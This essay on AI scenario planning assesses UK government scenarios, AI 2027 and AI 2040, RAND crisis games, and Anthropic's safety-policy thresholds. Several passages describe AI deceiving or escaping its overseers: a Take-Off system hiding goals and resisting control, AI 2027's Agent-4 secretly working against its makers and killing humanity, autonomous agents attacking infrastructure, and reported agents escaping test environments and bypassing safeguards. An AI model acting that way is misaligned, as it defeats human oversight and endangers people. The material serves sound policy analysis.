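| What the lowest level assumes about AI in 2030 | Position in early December 2026 |
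|---|---|
| It can automate many digital tasks | Already true |
| Constraints slow its progress | Too early to judge, because both stories put the slowdown after 2028 |
| It struggles with longer tasks | Partly overtaken, mainly in software |
| It struggles with open-ended tasks | Largely holds: at Google DeepMind people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes |
| It is not fully reliable | Holds: METR's 12-hour figure is for tasks that AI completes only half the time |
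| It cannot drive breakthroughs by itself | Overtaken in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| It does not learn continuously once people are using it | The autumn's results give no reason to think this has changed |

Mathematics probably came first because computers can check proofs, which lets AI systems practise on huge numbers of attempts with reliable feedback. The office had given this explanation itself and warned that progress in such fields may not carry over to designing experiments or forming hypotheses. A new drug, for example, still has to go through trials. However, the 2026 team listed mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts on its middle path, but not on its slow path. In that one field, AI had by 2026 reached roughly the level the middle path described for 2030.

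Slow Burn's description of AI in 2030 would be wrong even if AI progress had stopped completely in December 2026, because the AI of 2030 would still be able to do what it did that autumn. An official who used the scenario to plan research funding would be assuming weaker AI in 2030 than already exists. The scenario's main story, in which few firms give AI much freedom and few people lose their jobs, doesn't depend on whether AI can prove theorems. The office could correct the description by limiting the claim about breakthroughs to fields where nobody can check the answer automatically.

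Events have been less informative about safety. In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Twelve days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). These incidents look like early steps towards Open Frontier or Take-Off, but they also fit Augmented Growth, in which the world makes AI safe only because dangerous incidents have pushed it to.

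### Scenarios without probabilities

The office gives no likelihood for any scenario. It argues that more data or probability calculations can't resolve deep uncertainty, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. The scenarios also overlap. The future may combine them or move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%.

But a department with a limited budget has to decide how much weight to give each scenario. If the office won't estimate this, the department will, perhaps without noticing. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) made such a judgement when it adapted the scenarios for health and care. It treated high AI capability as a baseline and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, on the grounds that the question for Britain was how to deploy advanced AI, not whether it would exist. The autumn's results suggest that this was a reasonable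 assumption about capability, but a health service that plans only for capable AI won't find out what happens to its staffing if the tools arrive late or doctors can't rely on them. And if another department planned around Slow Burn, the government would lose the shared baseline that the office wants the scenarios to provide.

Officials could avoid this without agreeing on a forecast. They could ask, as RDM analysts do, how likely a scenario must be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose a backup system for hospitals costs £10 million and would prevent £500 million of damage in Take-Off but would be useless otherwise. It is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a 2% chance. Two officials who put the chance at 5% and 30% could both approve it.

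### Futures without new British policy

The office left any new action by the British government out of both sets of scenarios. If the scenarios already included a new AI law, a department using them to test a different law could not tell which law had caused an outcome.

But in reality Britain will act. The 2023 team conceded that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030, and Burnham is already seeking a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. The rule also fits awkwardly with Augmented Growth, in which the Five Eyes countries, including Britain, agree on safety standards for the most capable systems.

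The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, prefers to write the policy into the story. In AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, it argues that many proposals fall apart when somebody tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. The two approaches find different faults. Suppose the government wants to give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models before release, a power that the MPs' committee found missing. A stress test against the five scenarios might go like this:

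- **Slow Burn:** The right works fairly well, because American companies still lead and competition makes them want customers in Britain.
- **Open Frontier:** Many companies and countries compete, and most of the world outside America and Europe uses Chinese systems. The institute would never see some of the models that criminals use.
- **Augmented Growth:** The right works well, because allies have already agreed on common standards.
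- **Transformation Economy:** Two American companies dominate, and Britain depends on them. They could threaten to delay their products in Britain.
- **Take-Off:** The American government controls the best systems and gives its close allies limited access months later. The leading system also hides its real goals, so the institute might test it and find nothing wrong.

The test shows that the power depends on Britain's bargaining position, which the government might strengthen by acting with other countries. But the test treats each future as fixed. Anyone writing the policy into a story would have to ask how companies and other countries respond, for example whether companies give the institute a weaker version to test, or whether other countries copy the law and make it harder to refuse. A department could do the stress test first, since it takes less time, and write a full story only for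 the policies that pass.

### Take-Off and the missing middle

In the Take-Off scenario, AI begins to speed up AI research, and from 2029 AI systems outperform experts at nearly all mental work. The leading system has developed its own goals during training, including resisting human control, and hides them well. Governments in an arms race dismiss the warnings and let it run critical systems. Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows quickly. In the worst case, the system could threaten human existence by 2040.

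British pandemic planners had relied on a single worst case, and the 2023 AI set included superintelligence only as a wildcard. The 2026 set puts a catastrophe like this among its five official futures, which makes it much harder for a department to ignore. The office gives enough detail to plan against, such as how long allies would wait for access and which kinds of worker would lose their jobs. If departments do the exercise properly, the 2026 set could pass the test of alerting them to tail risks.

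One objection to Take-Off is that too much goes wrong in it at once. It has the highest score for capability and job losses and the lowest for security and cooperation. A policy that fails in this scenario might fail for any of these reasons, and officials may conclude, as Beta Co.'s managers did, that nothing they do would help.

The set also has no scenario that combines steady progress with unsafe AI, though according to the office's own evidence, safety measures tend to lag behind capability. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the two futures where AI progress continues steadily, score 5 and 4 out of 5 for security. AI systems escape human control only when progress has slowed, in Open Frontier, or become explosive, in Take-Off. The November incidents make the missing combination look quite plausible. With six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5, there are 15,625 possible combinations,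 so any set of five scenarios will leave gaps. But this one is close to the future many officials probably expect, and they could finish a stress test without asking what happens if ordinary progress produces AI that people can't control.

A department could fill the gap by rerunning Transformation Economy with a security score of 2. The office encourages departments to write their own versions of the scenarios.

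### Three years between versions

Rebuilding the scenarios takes time because the office has to gather evidence, run workshops across government and send drafts to reviewers. Departments also need a baseline that stays the same long enough for them to use it. The office tried to make the 2026 set last by describing outcomes in 2030 instead of particular AI models.

Even so, the scenario sets have dated quickly. The first was more than a year old when it became public in April 2025. Its scenarios included turning points for 2025, such as the "AI bust", which could have served as signposts if readers had received them in advance. The 2026 set needed a correction to its lowest capability level after four months.

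Its scenarios also diverge late. Progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and AI's big effects on jobs come from 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. For the next two years, officials won't be able to tell which scenario is unfolding from AI's abilities alone, and a policy that takes two years to carry out would be late if they waited until 2029 to start it. The office tells departments to ask what they would need to measure, but leaves them to choose the signposts. Thirteen departments would waste effort by each choosing their own, and some won't choose any.

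A full rewrite every few months would be too much work. But two people could check the descriptions of each level against new results four times a year and publish corrections, much as the Environment Agency checks its Thames indicators between revisions of the plan.

### What departments did with the scenarios

The office says that departments across government have used the first set to stress-test policies and that the set is in regular demand, but it does not name a policy that changed as a result. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a trade press account of the second set, describes only how departments are meant to use it.

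The DHSC project is the one concrete example. The department chose its three scenarios, extended them further ahead, and examined how each would affect staff, patients and fairness, among other things. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and used their input to refine the scenarios. It aimed to find actions that would work in several futures, but the published case study lists no such actions and no change to a budget or plan, so the only demonstrated result so far is better scenarios.

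Nobody has documented a change to government plans that resulted from the British scenarios, so on the available evidence they do not pass the test of revising plans. They may still have had an effect, because governments rarely publish internal stress tests, and a minister who quietly drops a weak proposal leaves no public record. The public learned what ministers had decided after Exercise Cygnus largely because an inquiry could demand the papers.

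The office's update of its own scenarios is the clearest example of revision. It dropped the idea that AI might disappoint, turned a fringe possibility into a full scenario, and published a table of what it had changed and why. That is good practice for forecasters, and departments could copy it with little effort by adding a paragraph to each major policy paper on which scenarios they tried and what they changed.

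## AI 2027 and RAND's AGI crisis games

The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios and didn't say which was most likely. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a single detailed scenario that was its members' best guess. RAND has been running exercises in which officials and analysts work through one imaginary AI crisis per session. *AI 2027* and the RAND exercises both get people to think through a single severe future, and both may leave them too attached to it.

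### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They started with the months up to mid-2025, continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play the governments and companies involved), and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

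The team aimed to predict accurately and did not mean the story as advice. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had some record as a forecaster. In a rougher scenario written in 2021, he correctly predicted American controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also got many things wrong, and AI 2027 would probably have found fewer readers if the earlier scenario had failed.

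In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, and about 50 that autumn with a system called Agent-4.

Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. A committee of company managers and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system, and the story splits into two branches.

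- **Race:** The committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. The successor wins the trust of officials, America and China build robot armies, and their AI systems arrange a sham peace. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.
- **Slowdown:** The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies, so the company shuts it down and builds a weaker system whose reasoning people can read. The President forces the trailing American companies to give up most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which leaves a few executives and officials with enormous power.

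The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible, then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The team doesn't recommend either path as a whole.

The story can prompt a reader in government to ask who would have the authority to switch off such a system, and how strong the evidence would have to be. The SWOT entry "AI improves faster than the rules can change" raises neither question.

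### The year in the title

Some readers took 2027 to be the year by which the team expected AGI. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that when they published, 2027 had been their single most likely year but their medians had been somewhat later.

The most likely year can be well before the median because AGI could be delayed by decades but can't arrive in the past. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. There is a 75% chance that AGI comes after 2027, so a planner who treats 2027 as the forecast will probably be wrong. Looking only at the median, though, may lead the planner to overlook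 the 25% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027.

AI Futures Project explained in AI 2027 that its predictions up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and that later ones were much less certain. It thought the changes described for 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years, although the title names a single year. In January 2026 the team published another explanation of how its forecasts had changed, with the subtitle "Correcting common misunderstandings".

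### How the forecasts moved

The team has revised its forecasts several times since. One of its milestones is an automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

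| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down |

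New data explains part of the change in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that METR's newer measurements showed faster growth in the length of task that AI can complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the task length that an automated coder would need to handle with 80% reliability from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That second change was a matter of judgment, and another forecaster could reasonably have kept the three-year figure.

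The November revision followed a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which put events five months ahead of their 2025 story. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

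METR's estimate is imprecise, and it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. The multiplier in AI 2027 covers only algorithms, which the team counted as about half of AI progress, so its 1.5 for early 2026 amounts to an overall speed-up of about 1.25. If the true value of METR's figure is 1.3, the part due to AI is also about 1.25. Anthropic was then at the end of 2026 roughly where OpenBrain had been at the start, and events are behind the story. Google DeepMind had also reported no significant speed-up a month earlier, though that may not apply to Anthropic.

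The AI 2027 team has anchored on its original forecast less than most forecasters do. It moved its dates later when progress disappointed and earlier when progress picked up, and it published its reasons. Its dates are now close to the original ones, so readers who never moved from 2027 may feel vindicated, although they ignored a year and a half of evidence.

### How the predictions scored

The team first scored progress at about 65% of the story's pace, averaging over categories of prediction. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead, the score rose to 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the 65% figure, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check in autumn 2025, found events only about a month behind the story's account of mid-2025.

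AI Futures Project admits that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because it wrote the story before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. This error matters more than most because the faster research in the story comes from AI doing the programming.

All these scores cover the part of the story that mostly extended existing trends. The part about a deceptive AI and a divided committee begins in 2027, and nobody can grade it yet. A good score for 2025 is a reason to trust the team's forecasts of test results and revenue, but it is little evidence about whether an AI like Agent-4 would deceive its makers.

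### Criticisms of the model

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped research the timelines for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the rest of the team did (FutureSearch, 2025). Six months after publication it still thought so, and cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was asked what was holding back coding agents and answered, "Actually making it work." Events since then have favoured the faster forecasters, at least on the team's reading. But a single story could not show this disagreement, which would have taught a planner more about the uncertainty than the story did.

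Other criticisms concern the use of METR's task lengths to forecast an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any length would. People also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, then $n$ doublings take

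$$T=d\,\frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}$$

months. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. It starts from METR's figure of 3.1 hours at 80% reliability in May 2026, with a first doubling of four months and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Task length an automated coder needs | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling is 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | June 2029 | June 2028 |
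| Three working years | End of 2029 | August 2028 |

Changing the shape of the curve moves the date by a year or more, while tripling the task length moves it by six months at most. On the quicker curve, the doublings take no more than 40 months in total, however many there are, so the task length would be infinite by September 2029. The curve must break down somewhere, but the data so far aren't enough to tell where.

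The team responded by adding other methods. Its preferred one uses uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. At an uplift of 1.5, AI adds 0.5 times their normal speed. The team estimates how quickly this added part doubles, which would take uplift from 1.5 to 2 and then to 3, and extends the trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder. This avoids guessing a task length but requires good measurements of uplift, and the team says it wishes it had better ones. Agreement between several weak methods is still stronger evidence than any one of them, provided their errors don't have a common cause.

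### What AI 2027 did to its readers

According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read the story, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended it as a way to notice important questions. The story therefore presented a very large audience with a tail risk that few officials had seen described in detail.

It is harder to establish whether AI 2027 changed its readers' minds. Nobody seems to have surveyed them before and after, and Bengio had worried about the risks it describes for years. Vance read it, but that doesn't show that he had been ignoring the danger or did anything differently afterwards. The evidence that readers anchored on 2027 is also indirect. The team probably published two corrections because readers were treating 2027 as the forecast, but nobody has counted how many did, or shown that an official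 planned around the date.

The AI Futures Project expected some of this. It calls anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario, and notes that writers may also overrate the likelihood of a future they have imagined in detail, as experiments on scenarios have found. It recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, and invited readers to write their own versions from the point where they thought the story went wrong. This is good advice, but few busy readers will write their own scenario.

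### Checking a policy against one story

Despite these risks, the team thinks more people should write such stories about their own proposals, because a policy can sound sensible until somebody has to explain what happens next. The labour ministry's programme to retrain clerks, for example, seems natural because workers displaced by past waves of automation moved into new jobs. AI Futures Project would have the ministry write out the next few years, in which AI automates all knowledge work and former clerks move into manual jobs. The ministry would then have to say whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long it would take AI researchers to solve robotics and automate them too. If it can't, it has found a gap in its plan.

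The team makes a similar argument about legal liability for AI developers. In its 2027 scenario, OpenBrain fears losing to a rival two months behind, and a law that lets victims sue would not change that. A supporter of liability could reply that the law is meant to address ordinary misuse, not to stop an arms race. The team accepts this reply but wants supporters to say which future they have in mind.

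The best evidence that the technique works comes from the team's own drafting. The team wanted America and China to agree to pause before either had built a superhuman coder. While writing the story, it realised that the two countries could not check each other's compliance, because much of the technology needed to do so did not exist yet. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its real policy priorities to match. The revision is documented, but this evidence comes only from the people who invented the exercise.

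The method depends on the writer guessing correctly how others will respond. The team suggests asking whether everyone in the story has already done whatever best serves their interests. One reader objected that governments often don't act on their interests, citing American tariffs and export controls. The objection is fair, but it is a better reason to write several versions with different leaders than to write none. A story in which the policy works proves little by itself. The team compares such a story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which isn't a reason to award the contract.

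### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, applied the technique to its own ideas. Its *AI 2040* describes a future in which America and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Companies make all their AI research public, dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders, and governments watch for cheating. The two powers also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing centres. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead writer, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

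Here the team recommends the deal and predicts only what would follow from it. The title could mislead in the opposite way from the last one, since nobody on the team expects superintelligence to take until 2040 without such a deal. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained in their launch post that, in the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

The team lists the plan's assumptions in a supplement, which is the first step of assumption-based planning. The most obvious load-bearing assumption is that the two governments will reach a deal and keep to it. The team's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, gives a reason to doubt this. In its slowdown ending, diplomats discuss ways to verify a treaty in December 2027 but achieve nothing, because neither side wants to be seen giving in. The team calls the new plan plausible enough to aim for, which is a much weaker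 claim than calling it probable. It also compares the plan with four others that cover the main ways America might respond, and a government could start from those when designing hedges.

Csaba Tóth, commenting on the launch post, thought the political assumptions needed more attention. He doubted that politicians would come to see AI and rivalry with China as one problem by 2028. He also pointed out that the government might take over the AI companies, which would be popular and has legal precedents. If he is right, leaving this out is a serious omission, because the plan relies on many private companies developing AI side by side.

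The story's deal may also come too late. By the team's November forecast, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, two years before the negotiators reach agreement. The team had said that it wanted action soon and picked the dates only because a story needs some. But a deal that requires new verification technology can't happen two years earlier without that technology. The plan needs a second version that starts early and relies on the verification methods that exist now.

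### How RAND's games work

Tabletop games are appealing partly because each player follows the interests of a role, so no single writer has to guess how everyone will respond. The games in RAND's Infinite Potential series are set the day after an AI crisis begins. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one session.

1. RAND invites 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. Often they play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.
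2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months ahead. Unless the briefing mentions a change, the rest of the world is as it is today.
3. The players discuss their aims and options, while notetakers record which questions the discussion turns on and what the players wish they had.
4. In a second turn the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and the players discuss it again.
5. The facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

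The whole session takes two hours. RAND chose this design because it considers the effects of AGI too uncertain for governments to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance. It expects American policy to develop through crises, so it uses the games to find out which plans and tools people would want when one starts.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide. The players' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected.

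| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and deter a move on Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it |
| An AI system out of human control | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

Preparing for war with China would end any chance of cooperating with it. The players therefore wanted the government to get much better at tracing AI attacks, and looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. RDM analysts similarly look for low-regret strategies, but the players found theirs through discussion.

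RAND held four of these sessions, and their results partly reflect who took part. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had only one official among its 12 players. RAND's designers also put loss of control in the scenario, so the sessions don't show whether players would have raised it themselves.

In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year while an American company claims to have it already (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Girven, who works on the games at RAND, reports that players wanted a credible way to check such claims. In the Viral Uplift games, players asked for better surveillance of disease outbreaks and of the spread of dangerous AI capabilities (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

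### The 26 economic games

In November 2026 RAND reported on 26 games about economic crisis, business and civil society, which it ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from all three sectors. The report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), concludes that disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job very quickly and that existing safety nets might not cope.

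The twenty-six groups' shared worry is weaker evidence than it sounds, because RAND had given them a crisis of roughly that kind to discuss. The games can't show how likely mass unemployment is. The more useful result is that players who took such a crisis as given thought the present tools inadequate, when they could have concluded that unemployment benefits and retraining would be enough. The labour ministry would want to know when in the game its programme stopped helping, and whether anything else worked.

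### Whether players changed their plans

After about a year of games, Girven reported 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND has now run hundreds of sessions. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes them as a way to test strategies and improve decisions in a crisis, but neither it nor anything else RAND has published about the games names a budget, law or emergency plan that a player changed afterwards. Officials may have taken ideas back to work without telling anyone, but so far there is no documented case of the games leading someone to revise a plan.

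They probably do better at making people take tail risks seriously. A senior official who spends two hours deciding whether to shut down America's robots has considered the problem in more detail than a list of threats would require. Having nine scenarios also helps keep RAND's analysts from fixing on one future. Players benefit less from this, since someone who attends one session sees only one crisis and may remember the rogue AI better than the other eight possibilities.

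RAND could find out cheaply whether any of this lasts. It could assign players to scenarios at random and ask them before the session, just after it and six months later how they would spend a fixed budget on preparations. With hundreds of sessions, it would soon have more data than any experiment on scenario planning so far.

Getting the players' suggestions carried out is the harder problem. Most of the work from Exercise Cygnus was still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, even with a government board to follow it up. RAND's players return to different employers after two hours, and RAND cannot assign them tasks or deadlines.

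## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Several AI companies have written down in advance what they will do if their models become dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar plans within a few months.

These policies are if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous ability and the safeguards that ability would require, then tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must put the safeguards in place before releasing the model or, at higher levels, before continuing development. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL) and wrote detailed rules only for the lower levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't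 put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In the terms of assumption-based planning, the test result is a signpost and the threshold is a trigger. The plan also has load-bearing assumptions of its own:

- Tests detect the ability in time. If the company finds out late, users or thieves may have had a dangerous model for months.
- The company will bear the cost. Safeguards block some legitimate customers, and a pause means lost revenue.
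- Rivals will not make waiting pointless. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards, the public is hardly any safer.

### The safeguards of May 2025

The ASL-3 threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They improved protection against theft of the model and used classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material.

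In a retrospective post, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop these classifiers. The company changed its product after a signpost appeared, so the policy seems to pass the test of revising plans. But the evidence for the policy's role comes from Anthropic, and some other companies have built similar classifiers.

The signpost was also hard to interpret. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

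Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. That was reasonable, since the risk of deaths from waiting outweighed the inconvenience of acting too early. But the company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and an ambiguous result was not very persuasive.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the classifiers was more likely to cause this than theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it just before the standard took effect that month.

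### The end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 rewrite, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter safeguards for the most dangerous abilities are now mostly recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's main reason was that rivals might make waiting pointless. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited ambiguous tests, slow government action, and safeguards that no company could build alone. For example, RAND had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but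 thought this would defeat their purpose. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This will be rare, since American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. If even one of those competitors cannot show this, the second promise does not apply.

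The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth much. In November a public statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should have done instead.

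The company's argument is serious, because a pause by one of several evenly matched competitors would buy little time and a good plan has to account for what rivals do. But Anthropic also wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it already had a hedge for that situation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that the company had said it could lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them. Anthropic could have waited for that signpost, but it gave up the commitment on the basis of a forecast.

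### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company has found this threshold hard to define.

| Date | When Anthropic considers the threshold met |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one |
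| July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, **or** it observes or expects progress at twice the normal pace, plausibly in large part because of AI |

Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If growing computing power and better methods together normally improve AI training ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would improve it 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since research also needs computers and time for experiments.

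Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why the company changed the threshold's definition in July. AI tools might be speeding up research a great deal while other sources of progress, such as new computing power, were running out. Overall progress would then be steady or slowing and might never take off, so Anthropic decided not to count this as crossing the threshold. This is a reasonable definition of runaway acceleration, but it allows a company to become heavily dependent on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

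METR, an outside organization, soon doubted whether Anthropic was reading the signpost correctly. It had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and to other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

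By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Early in November it told them it might be about to meet the threshold. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, the company also admitted that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened, and warned that it might rewrite the policy.

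On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible because the company based its 10 November decision on the overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Acting on expectations is a good way to compensate for a signpost that tends to appear late.

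Under the 2023 policy, a company that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards would have had to stop. Under the 2026 policy, crossing this threshold requires an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, along with work on security, internal monitoring and tests of the model's behaviour. The policy requires a delay only in the two situations described above.

### The training delay and the 14-day wait

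Anthropic then delayed its next model anyway. In September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed the model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

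The delay suggests that the company will accept some disadvantage, at least for a few weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, though forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay.

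No published trigger required the delay, but in April Anthropic added an option to its policy that lets it pause voluntarily. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will judge that progress itself, although it has begun to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and they may be able to check its judgment.

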